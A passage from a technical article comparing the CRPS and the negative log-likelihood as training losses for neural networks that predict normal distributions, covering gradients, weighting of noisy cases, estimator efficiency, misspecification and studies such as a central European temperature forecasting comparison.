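The derivative of the CRPS with respect to the mean is the forecast's probability above the outcome minus its probability below. An outcome at the 84th percentile gives 0.16 − 0.84 = −0.68, and because this is negative, gradient descent raises the mean. Once nearly all of the forecast's probability lies below the outcome, moving the outcome further away barely changes the derivative.

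The table gives the derivatives for σ = 1. For other values of σ, the values in the NLL columns are divided by σ and those in the CRPS columns stay the same.

| z | NLL, mean | NLL, σ | CRPS, mean | CRPS, σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.234 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.683 | −0.080 |
| 5 | −5 | −24 | −1.000 | −0.564 |
| 10 | −10 | −99 | −1.000 | −0.564 |

Under the NLL, one outcome at z = 10 pushes σ up as hard as 99 perfectly predicted outcomes push it down, whereas under the CRPS between two and three perfect predictions balance it. Common safeguards don't remove the NLL's imbalance. Gradient clipping shrinks the gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, and the Adam optimiser divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Both usually act on the gradient of a whole batch, so they limit the size of the step but not one outlier's share of it.

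An outcome leaves σ unchanged when the loss's derivative with respect to σ is zero. This happens at |z| = 1 under the NLL and at |z| = √(ln 2), or about 0.83, under the CRPS, where 2φ(z) = 1/√π. If the forecast is correct, 68% of outcomes lower σ under the NLL and 59% do so under the CRPS, while the rest raise it. The gradients average to zero under both losses, so the CRPS's lower threshold doesn't make its forecasts too wide. The CRPS limits how strongly outcomes in the tails can raise σ, so more outcomes are needed to balance those that lower it.

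The network's raw output passes through a function that makes σ positive, so the gradient is multiplied by that function's derivative. With softplus this factor is at most 1, so the CRPS gradient stays bounded. With an exponential the factor is σ itself. The NLL gradient on the raw output is then 1 − z², whatever the value of σ. The CRPS gradient is σ(2φ(z) − 1/√π), which is bounded in z but grows with σ. A network with an exponential output can therefore receive large CRPS gradients from cases where it predicts a very wide distribution.

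### Quiet cases and noisy cases

Near the correct parameters, the average gradient is close to zero, and the curvature of the expected loss determines how much an error in the parameters increases that loss. For the CRPS, the second derivative with respect to the mean is 2φ(z)/σ. When z is standard normal, φ(z) averages 1/(2√π), so the expected curvature is 1/(σ√π). The expected curvature is 1/σ² for the NLL and 1 for half the squared error.

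Suppose one network has to predict a quiet case with a true standard deviation of 0.1 and a noisy case with a true standard deviation of 1.

| | Squared error | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature in the mean | 1 | 1/(σ√π) | 1/σ² |
| Cost of an error of 0.01 in the quiet case, relative to the same error in the noisy case | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of an error of 0.1σ in the quiet case, relative to an error of 0.1σ in the noisy case | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |

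The CRPS lies between squared error and the NLL in how much weight it gives to low-noise cases. If the network could use its limited capacity to reduce the mean error by the same small amount in either a low-noise or a high-noise case, squared error would fall equally in both, while the NLL would fall much more in the low-noise case.

The last row of the table measures errors relative to the noise. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) calls a score locally scale invariant if a small error of a given relative size receives the same penalty at every noise level. The paper proves that the logarithmic score has this property under mild conditions. The CRPS and the absolute error weight such errors in proportion to σ, and squared error in proportion to σ².

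The same pattern holds for errors in the spread. Overstating σ by 50% raises the expected NLL by 0.128 in both cases, but raises the expected CRPS by 0.028 in the noisy case and only 0.0028 in the quiet one. Bolin and Wallin, writing about ranking finished models, point out that a model with better forecasts for the noisy cases will probably have the better average CRPS even if it is much worse on the quiet ones. Training minimises the same kind of average, so it also rewards improving the noisy forecasts at the expense of the quiet ones.

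The two losses also weight errors in the mean and the spread differently within a single case. A 10% error in σ raises the NLL as much as a mean error of 0.14σ does, but it raises the CRPS only as much as a mean error of 0.07σ. Training on the CRPS therefore puts less pressure on a network with limited capacity to get σ exactly right.

Users don't always want relative errors weighted equally. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A locally scale-invariant score doesn't weight counties by population, so a person in a small county counts for more than a person in a large one. The CRPS gives large counties more weight, which is probably closer to what a health ministry wants. It's less clear why noisy cases should dominate when they are merely hard to predict, as with weather stations far from any neighbour.

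### Scaling the targets

Dividing each predicted quantity by its standard deviation in the training data puts different quantities on the same scale, but it doesn't do the same for different cases of one quantity. If wind speed is three times as variable at one station as at another, relative errors at the first station still count three times as much.

Modellers can change how much each case counts by multiplying its CRPS by a fixed weight, such as one over the historical standard deviation for that station and month. The score remains strictly proper as long as the weight is positive and depends only on information available before the outcome, because the same forecast still minimises each case's expected loss. Dividing by the network's own predicted σ doesn't work, because the network can then reduce its loss by making σ very large.

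Bolin and Wallin's scaled CRPS is a proper alternative that needs no historical data. Written as a loss, it is

$$\frac{E|X-y|}{E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log E|X-X'|$$

The average error is now divided by the forecast's own average spread, and the logarithm penalises the network for inflating that spread. For a normal forecast, the curvature in the mean is 1/(2σ²), which depends on σ in the same way as the curvature of the NLL. But the derivative with respect to σ is no longer bounded. It grows linearly with |z|, more slowly than the quadratic growth under the NLL.

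Bounded gradients are another practical reason to normalise targets. A network that predicts air pressure in pascals might start with a predicted mean near zero, while typical values are around 101,000. Under the CRPS, the gradient with respect to the mean has a magnitude of at most 1 for each case, however far away the outcome is. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, the mean would take about ten million steps to reach typical values if only the output bias were adjusted. Subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation reduces the distance to a few units.

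### When the network widens the forecast instead of learning the mean

The weighting by 1/σ² can stop a network trained on the NLL from learning a simple function. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on a sine wave of amplitude 0.4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The mean reached its best fit in 100,000 updates with squared error, but a network trained with the NLL still missed part of the wave after 10 million. Other optimisers, architectures and hyperparameters gave the same result.

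The network first learned roughly the best straight line and raised σ to match the remaining errors. This state was locally stable because errors above and below the line cancelled. Then the left end of the curve began to fit, and σ shrank there. The NLL gradient on the mean is the residual divided by σ², so once σ has shrunk to the size of a residual r, the gradient is about 1/r. Small errors there then produce large gradients, and the rest of the curve has less and less influence on training.

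Seitzer and colleagues also describe the weighting as a change in how often training samples each point. In their example, each point had a probability of about 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling, but the weighting reduced the effective probability to about 1 in 100,000 for points in the badly fitted region.

Whether this is a defect depends on why the residuals are large. If some training labels are simply wrong, ignoring them is useful. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour, 2023) derives the same 1/r gradient, calls it loss attenuation, and uses it in classification to resist mislabelled examples. But in a dataset of sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points the NLL ignored were the most important, because they captured the physical interactions. A large residual alone doesn't show whether the label is noisy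 or the case is difficult.

### Remedies for the NLL

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each case's NLL by σ to the power 2β. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it computes derivatives, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and β = 1 gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. In their experiments, β = 0.5 usually gave the best compromise between accuracy and likelihood. The β-NLL doesn't measure forecast quality, so they recommend monitoring training with the ordinary NLL.

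With the recommended setting β = 0.5, the β-NLL gradient on the mean is −z. The CRPS gradient is 1 − 2Φ(z), which is about −0.8z for small z and levels off at ±1. Near the optimum, the two losses therefore weight cases in the same way. They differ mainly in the tails, where the β-NLL gradients are unbounded.

Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, noted that the β-NLL paper didn't check whether the variance was calibrated. Their method gives the mean the gradient of squared error and stops the variance gradient from reaching the layers the two outputs share. The mean then trains exactly as it would in a network without a variance output, so adding that output can't make the mean worse.

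The drawback of this guarantee is that the shared layers learn only what helps to predict the mean. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data in which one input determines the mean and another determines the noise. A network trained only for the mean may discard the second input, leaving the variance output without the information it needs. Stirn and colleagues' method had a worse test NLL than ordinary NLL training on each of nine properties of small molecules from the QM9 dataset.

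Another remedy is to have the network output the natural parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². The gradient on the first output is then μ − y, without any division by the variance. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data, compares a new training objective with natural parameters, β-NLL and Stirn and colleagues' method.

*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives uncertain cases more weight. It covers tasks such as estimating age from a photograph, where very old faces are rare and the network's errors on them are large. Its loss multiplies the squared error by 1 + wσ, where w is larger for rare target values. On three benchmarks, the method had the best results on two of three measures for rare cases. It also includes a separate technique for organising the network's internal features, so the improvement may not all come from the loss.

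The table compares the size of the gradient on the mean for a residual r. For natural parameters, it refers to the output μ/σ².

| Loss | Gradient size | Weight as σ grows |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | r/σ² | Falls quickly |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | r/σ | Falls |
| CRPS | 2Φ(r/σ) − 1 | Falls once σ exceeds r |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | r | Constant |
| Stirn and colleagues | r | Constant |
| Natural parameters | r | Constant |
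| Zhou and colleagues | r(1 + wσ) | Rises |

Jordahn and colleagues generally did not observe this failure in their experiments. They found that many existing methods performed well if they trained until the mean converged and then recalibrated the variance on separate data. The problem was much milder on the QM9 data than on the sine wave. The mean predictions from ordinary NLL training were 4–7% worse than those of a fixed-variance network on four energy-related properties, but equal or better on several others.

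In some tasks, learning the variance improves the mean. In *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once*, Bahl, Elmer and colleagues (2026) trained networks to approximate a computationally intensive calculation in particle physics. On data without noise, the ordinary NLL gave the most accurate predictions, followed by squared error and then the NLL with natural parameters. With 5% noise everywhere, the two NLL versions performed similarly, and squared error did worse than both. *Halo* (2026) also presents evidence that learning the spread improves point forecasts for time series.

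Jordahn and colleagues consider the opposite error, a σ that is too small, more serious for large networks. A network that can fit every training point exactly drives its residuals to zero, and σ shrinks with them. Changing how the cases are weighted does not address this. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested β-NLL with β = 1 and a loss adapted from Stirn and colleagues on networks that infer the parameters of a simulator. Forecasts were still overconfident with both losses, because the variance still came from residuals on the data used to train the mean. β-NLL improved the test log-likelihood by about 0.9. Cross-fitting, which uses residuals on withheld data, improved it by more than ten times as much.

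The CRPS doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting either. At a residual of zero, its derivative with respect to σ is 0.234, so gradient descent keeps shrinking σ. The collapse is steadier than under the NLL, where the derivative is 1/σ and the collapse speeds up as σ falls. Only regularisation, early stopping or withheld data can prevent it.

### How far the CRPS escapes

The CRPS avoids part of the sine-wave problem. Suppose σ has adapted to typical residuals of 0.01 where the fit is good and 0.3 where it is bad, so that |z| is about 1 in both regions.

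| Gradient size on the mean | Squared error | CRPS | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted region | 0.01 | 0.68 | 100 |
| Badly fitted region | 0.3 | 0.68 | 3.3 |

Under the CRPS, a point in the badly fitted region produces as large a gradient as one in the well-fitted region, whereas under the NLL its gradient is 30 times smaller. The regions share weights, so a change that improves the fit in one may slightly disturb the other. Because the losses differ in curvature, the same small shift in the mean raises the NLL 900 times as much in the well-fitted region as in the other, and the CRPS 30 times as much. It raises the squared error equally in both. The CRPS therefore still favours preserving the fit in the well-fitted region over improving it in the other, though far less than the NLL does.

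The mean gradient also shrinks if σ becomes too large. With a residual of 0.3, raising σ from 0.3 to 3 reduces the CRPS gradient by a factor of about 9, from 0.68 to 0.08, and the NLL gradient by a factor of 100, from 3.3 to 0.033. If σ grows much further, the CRPS gradient falls roughly as 1/σ.

The CRPS corrects an excessive σ better than the NLL does. When σ is far larger than the residual, the CRPS derivative for σ stays close to 0.234, while the NLL derivative is about 1/σ and so shrinks as the forecast gets wider. A network trained on the CRPS therefore gets a steady signal to narrow its forecast, and narrowing it strengthens the signal for the mean. But if all residuals in a region have the same size r, the CRPS is lowest at σ = 1.2r and the NLL at σ = r, so a poor mean leads to a wide forecast under both losses.

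### Tests on dynamical systems

*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) shows how these differences affect networks that have to predict many steps ahead. Its models predict a system's next state from its current one. To predict further ahead, a model feeds its own predictions back in as inputs, so small errors can accumulate. The last layer has a probability distribution over its weights, and each dimension of the state has one learned noise level that is the same for all inputs.

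The experiment compared six losses for training the same model. Three use teacher forcing, where the model predicts each step from the true previous state. The other three are autoregressive, so the model continues from its own predictions during training, as it does in use. One of these, the mixture NLL, applies the logarithmic score to a mixture built from several sampled predictions.

The benchmark covered 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic, and used 11 measures of forecast quality on each, for a total of 198 comparisons. Brunzema and colleagues also tested the models on recorded data from a balancing one-wheeled robot. The last column of the table gives the median error in the robot's predicted state after 100 steps.

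| Training loss | Inputs during training | Average rank (1 is best) | First places | Robot error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step NLL | True states | 3.78 | 9 | 0.371 |
| Multi-step NLL | True states | 2.83 | 46 | 0.403 |
| Multi-step CRPS | True states | 2.12 | 85 | 0.200 |
| Autoregressive NLL | Own predictions | 5.21 | 10 | 0.031 |
| Autoregressive CRPS | Own predictions | 3.24 | 28 | 0.021 |
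| Mixture NLL | Own predictions | 3.83 | 20 | 0.026 |

With true states as inputs, the CRPS was significantly better than the NLL across the benchmark. In the autoregressive pair, the advantage of the CRPS was that it trained successfully where the NLL did not. The NLL version produced infinite or undefined gradients on all 13 chaotic systems, and Brunzema and colleagues ranked those failed runs last. On the five systems where the NLL version trained successfully, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable.

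One of the simulated systems comes close to testing variance inflation directly. A point moves around a loop, quickly in some parts and slowly in others. The data record its position at regular time intervals, so about 82% of the samples come from the slow parts. The model makes larger errors in the fast parts, and under the NLL these errors inflated the learned noise well above its true value of 0.01. The CRPS versions recovered values close to 0.01. This doesn't test whether σ can grow in one region and suppress learning there, as it did with the sine wave, because the model has only one noise level per dimension. The result is partly due to the two losses having different optima when the model can't fit all the data.

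Brunzema and colleagues also recorded the gradient norms in the layers below the output, before clipping. With true states as inputs, the CRPS gave by far the smallest gradients, and the multi-step NLL gave gradients that were orders of magnitude larger. The large gradients did little harm in this setting, and models trained successfully with both losses on every system.

The bounds on the CRPS derivatives apply only to the predicted mean and standard deviation. To get the gradient for a weight inside the network, the training program multiplies these derivatives by the sensitivity of the outputs to that weight, which is not bounded. In autoregressive training, it also multiplies by the sensitivity of each predicted state to the one before. If a small disturbance grows by 20% per step, it is almost 1,500 times larger after 40 steps. That factor enters the CRPS gradient through the chain of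 sensitivities. Under the NLL it can enter twice, because the prediction error grows along the same path and the NLL gradient is proportional to the error.

The measurements fit this account. The CRPS gradients were much larger in autoregressive training than with true states, but typically no larger than those of the multi-step NLL. The autoregressive NLL had the largest gradients on the systems where it could train. All the losses used the same clipping limit, and clipping wasn't enough to make the autoregressive NLL train on the other systems. The limit wasn't tuned for any of the losses, and a different limit or learning rate might have helped.

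On the robot data, feeding the model its own predictions during training instead of the true states reduced the error after 100 steps by about a factor of ten under either score, while switching from the NLL to the CRPS reduced it by a third to a half. When trained autoregressively with the NLL, the model diverged on training sequences longer than 40 steps, but with the CRPS it remained stable up to 100, the longest length tested.

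A model could train stably and still produce miscalibrated forecasts. On a simulated spiral, the 90% intervals of the autoregressive CRPS model typically covered 83% of outcomes, compared with 90% for the multi-step CRPS and 97% for the mixture NLL. Brunzema and colleagues could raise the coverage by increasing the penalty on the last layer's departure from its initial distribution, though this slightly reduced accuracy. They recommend using separate data to choose the penalty's strength.

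## What each loss fits when the model family is wrong

If training goes well, it ends at the distribution with the lowest average loss among those the network can output. Dombry and Zaoui split the distance between this distribution and the truth into estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from having a limited number of cases, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best distribution in the model's family, and more data can't reduce it. It is zero when the family contains the true distribution. Otherwise, minimizing the NLL and minimizing the CRPS can select different members of the family, however much data there is.

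### When the family is right

Wessel and colleagues call the choice of strictly proper score "largely insignificant" when the model family is right, because with enough data every such score recovers the true parameters. With a limited sample, the estimates vary around the true values. Under standard conditions, no other consistent estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. Another estimator's efficiency is the variance of the maximum likelihood estimator divided by that estimator's variance.

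Yuen and Stoev (2013), in *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models*, prove that minimum-CRPS estimates approach a normal distribution around the truth, and derive their variance. For one parameter and n cases, it is

$$\frac{V}{nH^2}$$

where V is the variance of the loss's derivative over the possible outcomes and H is the average second derivative, both at the true parameter.

The derivative of the CRPS with respect to the mean of a normal distribution is 1 − 2Φ(z). If the forecast is correct, this derivative is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, so its variance V is 1/3. The average second derivative is 1/(σ√π), so the estimated mean has variance πσ²/(3n). Maximum likelihood gives σ²/n, so the efficiency of the CRPS is 3/π, or about 95%.

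The derivative of the CRPS with respect to the standard deviation σ is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. Its variance is 2/(π√3) − 1/π, or about 0.049, and the average second derivative is 1/(2σ√π). The estimate of σ therefore has variance (8/√3 − 4)σ²/n.

| Parameter | Variance, maximum likelihood | Variance, minimum CRPS | Efficiency | Extra data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | σ²/n | 1.047σ²/n | 95% | 5% |
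| Standard deviation | 0.5σ²/n | 0.619σ²/n | 81% | 24% |

*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* fits a normal distribution to each of 1,000 simulated samples of 500 values, with a true standard deviation σ of 2. For samples of this size, the formulas give the estimate of σ a standard error of about 0.063 under maximum likelihood and 0.070 under the CRPS. The simulation agrees with these figures, since the two sets of estimates looked very similar, with slightly less variation in σ under maximum likelihood.

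How much efficiency the CRPS loses depends on the family. For a logistic distribution, the two losses have proportional gradients for the location, so the CRPS is as efficient as maximum likelihood there, and its efficiency for the scale is 92%. Yuen and Stoev fitted a model of joint extremes in five variables with a weighted multivariate version of the CRPS, which was much less efficient. With 1,000 cases, the estimates of the two parameters had standard deviations of 0.158 and 0.015, compared with 0.100 and 0.008 for maximum likelihood. They describe their estimator as about half as efficient, which fits the ratio of standard deviations. The ratio of variances is only about 30–40%, so the CRPS would need roughly three times as many cases to match the precision of maximum likelihood.

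Uneven noise also makes the CRPS less efficient. Suppose half the cases have a standard deviation of 1 and half have 3, and the only unknown is a mean that all cases share. Maximum likelihood weights each case by 1/σ², which is optimal for normal data. The CRPS in effect weights each case by 1/σ, which gives the noisy cases too much weight and lowers the efficiency from 95% with equal noise to 76%. A network that predicts a different σ for each case is closer to this example than to the equal-noise case.

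Methods that assume no family have no approximation error of this kind, but they need far more data. In *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022) derived the best possible worst-case rate at which the excess CRPS shrinks with more data, if the true distribution changes smoothly with the inputs. This rate is the same as for predicting only the mean with squared error. With ten inputs and the strongest smoothness they consider, halving the excess takes about 64 times as much data.

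### Too wide or too narrow

Most forecasts are wrong to some degree, so it matters how a loss ranks wrong forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that a forecast that is too wide by some factor has a higher expected CRPS than one that is too narrow by the same factor. This holds in any scale family, meaning all the distributions that result from stretching or shrinking one distribution by a factor σ, when the true distribution has σ = 1.

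The proof takes two steps. Write D(a, b) for the Cramér distance, the integrated squared difference between the CDFs, when the forecast has scale a and the truth has scale b. The distance is symmetric, so D(σ, 1) = D(1, σ). Stretching both distributions by σ stretches the horizontal axis without changing the heights of the CDFs, so it multiplies the distance by σ. Therefore D(1, σ) = σ D(1/σ, 1), and

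$$D(\sigma,1)=\sigma\,D(1/\sigma,1)$$

Doubling the scale thus costs exactly twice as much as halving it, whatever the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution with a true standard deviation of 1, the excess losses are

$$D(\sigma,1)=\frac{\sqrt{2(1+\sigma^2)}-1-\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\log\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}-\frac12$$

| Forecast σ | Excess CRPS | Excess NLL |
|---|---|---|
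| 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.807 |
| 1.5 | 0.028 | 0.128 |
| 2 | 0.092 | 0.318 |

The NLL penalizes a forecast that is too narrow more than one that is too wide by the same factor, because the narrow forecast gives very low density to outcomes that occur fairly often. The CRPS has the opposite asymmetry. Halving the standard deviation is penalized as much as multiplying it by 3.55 under the NLL, but only as much as multiplying it by 1.66 under the CRPS.

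The theorem's finding that the CRPS penalizes overstating σ more than understating it depends on comparing errors by ratio. If we compare equal differences and the true σ is 1, a forecast of 0.5 scores worse than a forecast of 1.5 under both losses. The asymmetry is also slight for small errors. Overstating σ by a factor of 1.1 raises the expected CRPS only 10% more than understating it by the same factor, and both increases are close to 0.001.

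For the CRPS, the result holds in every scale family with a finite mean. For the NLL, the family determines which error is penalized more. Being too wide raises the loss less than being too narrow for the normal, exponential, Laplace, gamma and Weibull scale families. Being too wide raises it more for the inverse gamma distribution, whose density falls extremely fast near zero, so overstating the scale leaves almost no density on small outcomes that do occur. For the Cauchy distribution, the NLL penalizes both errors equally.

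The order also reverses for some parameters that aren't scales, such as the shape of a gamma or Pareto distribution and the rate of a Poisson distribution. If the true Poisson rate is 10, forecasting 20 adds 3.07 to the expected NLL and forecasting 5 adds 1.93.

Shifting a correct forecast's location up or down by the same amount increases the expected CRPS equally in any family, but this is guaranteed for the NLL only if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose the outcomes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no probability below zero. Shifting the forecast down by 0.5 adds 0.5 to the expected NLL, while shifting it up by 0.5 makes the expected NLL infinite because some outcomes fall where the forecast has no density. Either shift adds 0.107 to the expected CRPS.

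### Rankings and hedging

These asymmetries affect how real forecasters rank. The Covid-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths in each US state from dozens of teams. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters under both losses. The four with the widest forecasts all ranked at least as high under the NLL as under the CRPS, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest forecasts all ranked at least as high under the CRPS as under the NLL, and 1.75 places higher on average. The hub stores forecasts as quantiles, so the researchers had to construct densities to compute the NLL, and the rankings may partly reflect how they did this. They found the same pattern in the M5 Uncertainty Competition, a retail sales forecasting contest whose organisers published the forecasts of the best 50 of almost 900 teams.

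A more controlled test used summer maximum temperatures from 30 climate models. At locations where a model's distribution was too wide, Buchweitz and colleagues made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average Cramér distance fell for all 30 models. Where a distribution was too narrow, they made it too wide, and the average Kullback–Leibler divergence fell for all 30. The simulated and observed temperatures don't belong to one scale family, so the pattern extends beyond the theorem's conditions.

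The asymmetry also gives forecasters a reason to hedge by issuing a different distribution from the one they learned from the training data. Suppose the learned distribution is normal with standard deviation 1, but after training the standard deviation will change to either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability. Among normal forecasts, the expected NLL is lowest at σ = 1.46 and the expected CRPS at σ = 1.15.

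A wider forecast can be the better hedge under the CRPS, even though the theorem shows that the CRPS penalizes wide forecasts more. The theorem compares different forecasts of the same true distribution, but a hedge is one forecast scored against several possible true distributions, and errors on the wide one contribute more to the average. Buchweitz and colleagues prove that hedging under the NLL means widening the forecast for the normal and several other families. Under the CRPS, the direction depends on the family, and they prove that hedging also means widening the forecast for the exponential distribution. Training can't make this adjustment by itself, because the training data don't contain the later change.

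### Fitting a normal distribution to data with outliers

A mixture of narrow and wide distributions can also describe a dataset with occasional large errors. Suppose 95% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the other 5% come from one with mean 0 and variance 25, but the model can output only one normal distribution.

The NLL is lowest when the forecast has the same mean and variance as the data. The variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, so σ = 1.48. The CRPS is lowest when its average derivative with respect to σ is zero, which requires

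$$\sqrt2\left(\frac{0.95\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}+\frac{0.05\,\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+25}}\right)=1$$

The solution is σ = 1.08, close to the standard deviation of the ordinary cases. The table compares the half-widths of the central prediction intervals and the share of outcomes they cover.

| Nominal interval | True half-width | NLL half-width | NLL coverage | CRPS half-width | CRPS coverage |
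|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 66% | 0.73 | 51% |
| 90% | 1.83 | 2.44 | 95% | 1.77 | 89% |
| 99% | 6.41 | 3.82 | 98% | 2.78 | 97% |

The CRPS fit's 50% and 90% intervals are nearly the right width, while the NLL fit's are much too wide. Both fits' 99% intervals are far too narrow. Outcomes fall outside the CRPS fit's 99% interval 3.4 times as often as they should, compared with 2.2 times for the NLL fit. The CRPS fit is therefore better for planning for ordinary days, but neither fit is much use for planning around rare events.

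A model can miss most of the tail and still have an average CRPS within about 0.1% of the best possible score. The average CRPS is 0.7095 for the true distribution, 0.7104 for the CRPS fit and 0.727 for the NLL fit.

The two fits differ more when the outliers are more extreme. If the outliers' standard deviation is 50 instead of 5, the NLL fit has σ = 11.2, which describes neither group, while the CRPS fit has σ = 1.11. However extreme this 5% becomes, the σ of the CRPS fit never rises above about 1.115.

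Statisticians often describe this as robustness, but they define it differently. *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference* (2014) calls a scoring rule robust if the resulting estimator has a bounded influence function, meaning that a single outcome, however extreme, can move the estimate only a limited distance. By this definition, the CRPS is robust for a normal forecast. In a sample of 1,000, one outcome at z = 10 raises the fitted σ by about 5% under maximum likelihood and 0.2% under the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin instead require the score itself to stay bounded, which the CRPS does not, because it grows in proportion to the outcome's distance from the forecast. They also show that the CRPS can be more sensitive than the NLL, for example with a Student's t forecast, where the NLL grows only with the logarithm of that distance.

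When we fit a normal distribution to other symmetric data, the NLL fit always has the true standard deviation. The CRPS fit's standard deviation depends on the shape of the data distribution and isn't always smaller.

| True distribution | σ from the CRPS, relative to the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.11 |
| Normal | 1.00 |
| Logistic | 0.94 |
| Laplace | 0.84 |
| The mixture above | 0.73 |

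The CRPS fit is narrower for the heavy-tailed distributions and wider for the uniform distribution, which has no tails.

### Temperature forecasts in central Europe

Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) made the most thorough comparison on real data in *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*. Earlier weather studies, starting with the Pacific Northwest regression, had often found that CRPS fits were sharper and better calibrated than maximum likelihood fits. Gebetsberger and colleagues suspected that this happened because the assumed distribution was wrong.

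They corrected ECMWF temperature forecasts at 11 sites in Austria, Italy, Switzerland and Germany, using data from 2011 to 2016. Lead times ranged from 6 to 96 hours in three-hour steps. They fitted a separate regression for each of the 311 available combinations of site and lead time, and checked 581,076 pairs of forecasts and observations. In each regression, the location depended on the ensemble mean and the season, and the scale depended on the ensemble's standard deviation.

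They fitted models that assumed a normal, logistic or Student's t distribution, using both methods for each. The logistic distribution has somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The t distribution has an extra parameter, the degrees of freedom, and its tails get heavier as this parameter falls. All results came from tenfold cross-validation, with each model tested on the tenth of the data left out when fitting it.

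The pattern is clear at one Alpine site, where the simulation resolves the valleys poorly. With a normal distribution, the CRPS fit had narrower 90% intervals than the maximum likelihood fit at every lead time. At some lead times, the maximum likelihood intervals covered too many outcomes and the CRPS intervals too few, as in the mixture example. At 24 hours, the PIT histogram for maximum likelihood had a large hump in the middle. The histogram for the CRPS fit had a smaller hump but higher peaks at the ends, giving it a W shape. With a t distribution, the two methods gave almost identical forecasts and nearly flat histograms.

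We should expect the W shape when a normal forecast is fitted to heavy-tailed data. The extreme outcomes increase the fitted σ, which makes the forecast too wide for ordinary outcomes, so too many fall near the middle. The forecast's tails are still too light, so too many outcomes also fall at the extremes, and too few fall in between.

Heavier tails also helped at most of the other sites and lead times. The table gives the share of the 311 regressions in which the new distribution scored better than a normal distribution fitted by the same method.

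| Distribution | Fitted by | Better CRPS | Better NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Minimum CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic | Maximum likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Student's t | Minimum CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student's t | Maximum likelihood | 86% | 97% |

Changing the distribution improved the CRPS of the maximum likelihood fit more often than that of the CRPS fit. This makes sense if the CRPS fit had already avoided some of the damage from the wrong tails. As in other comparisons, each method generally did better on the score it had minimised.

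The heaviest tails weren't always best. For forecasts 18 hours ahead, with all sites combined, the logistic distribution gave a nearly flat histogram, while the t distribution gave an M-shaped one with too few outcomes at the extremes, a sign that its tails were too heavy. Gebetsberger and colleagues suggest that a single fixed value for the degrees of freedom may have been too simple, since the tails could change with the season. At the Alpine site, the tails varied with the time of day and were heaviest at night.

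Real data can't show which fit is closer to the truth, so the researchers also ran simulations. They generated 5,000 cases resembling the Alpine data, with outcomes from a logistic distribution, and repeated this 1,000 times. When they fitted a logistic model, both methods recovered the true coefficients, and the maximum likelihood estimates varied slightly less. When they fitted a normal model, both methods still recovered the true location coefficients, but maximum likelihood gave a wider distribution than the CRPS did. In larger samples of up to 50,000 cases, the difference between the methods disappeared for the logistic model, but the histogram for the normal model stayed W-shaped. When they fitted a logistic model to normal data, the histogram was M-shaped.

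### Disagreement as a warning

Gebetsberger and colleagues conclude that a difference between the two fits suggests that the assumed distribution is wrong. If the family is right, both methods estimate the same parameters, so any difference comes from sampling noise and should shrink as data accumulate. If the difference persists, the two losses have different optima, which can happen only if the model can't output the true distribution.

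We can use the efficiency results to estimate how large a difference noise alone would cause. For a normal distribution with constant σ, the gap between the two estimates of σ has a standard deviation of about 0.34σ/√n, or 1.1% of σ with 1,000 cases. If the data were logistic, the gap would be about 6% of σ, more than five times that standard deviation. Fitting the model with both losses is therefore a sensitive test for tails of the wrong weight. A narrower CRPS fit suggests that the data have heavier tails than the model, and a wider one suggests lighter tails.

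A wrong equation for the mean can also make the two fits differ, since the losses weight noisy cases differently. Agreement doesn't prove that the family is right, because some departures from the normal distribution have effects on the two fits that cancel. With neural networks, the two training runs may also stop at different points for reasons unrelated to the family, so it's worth repeating each run from several random starts before concluding much from a difference.

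Later work sometimes cites the temperature study for a stronger claim than its results support. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization using a Gibbs Posterior* (2025) cites it, along with the Pacific Northwest study, as evidence that CRPS estimation can give sharper and better calibrated forecasts under misspecification. In the temperature study, Gebetsberger and colleagues found sharper forecasts and better calibration in the middle of the distribution, but worse calibration in the tails. They did not recommend either method over the other and instead advised finding a better distribution, after which the choice of loss made little difference.

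### The argument over locality

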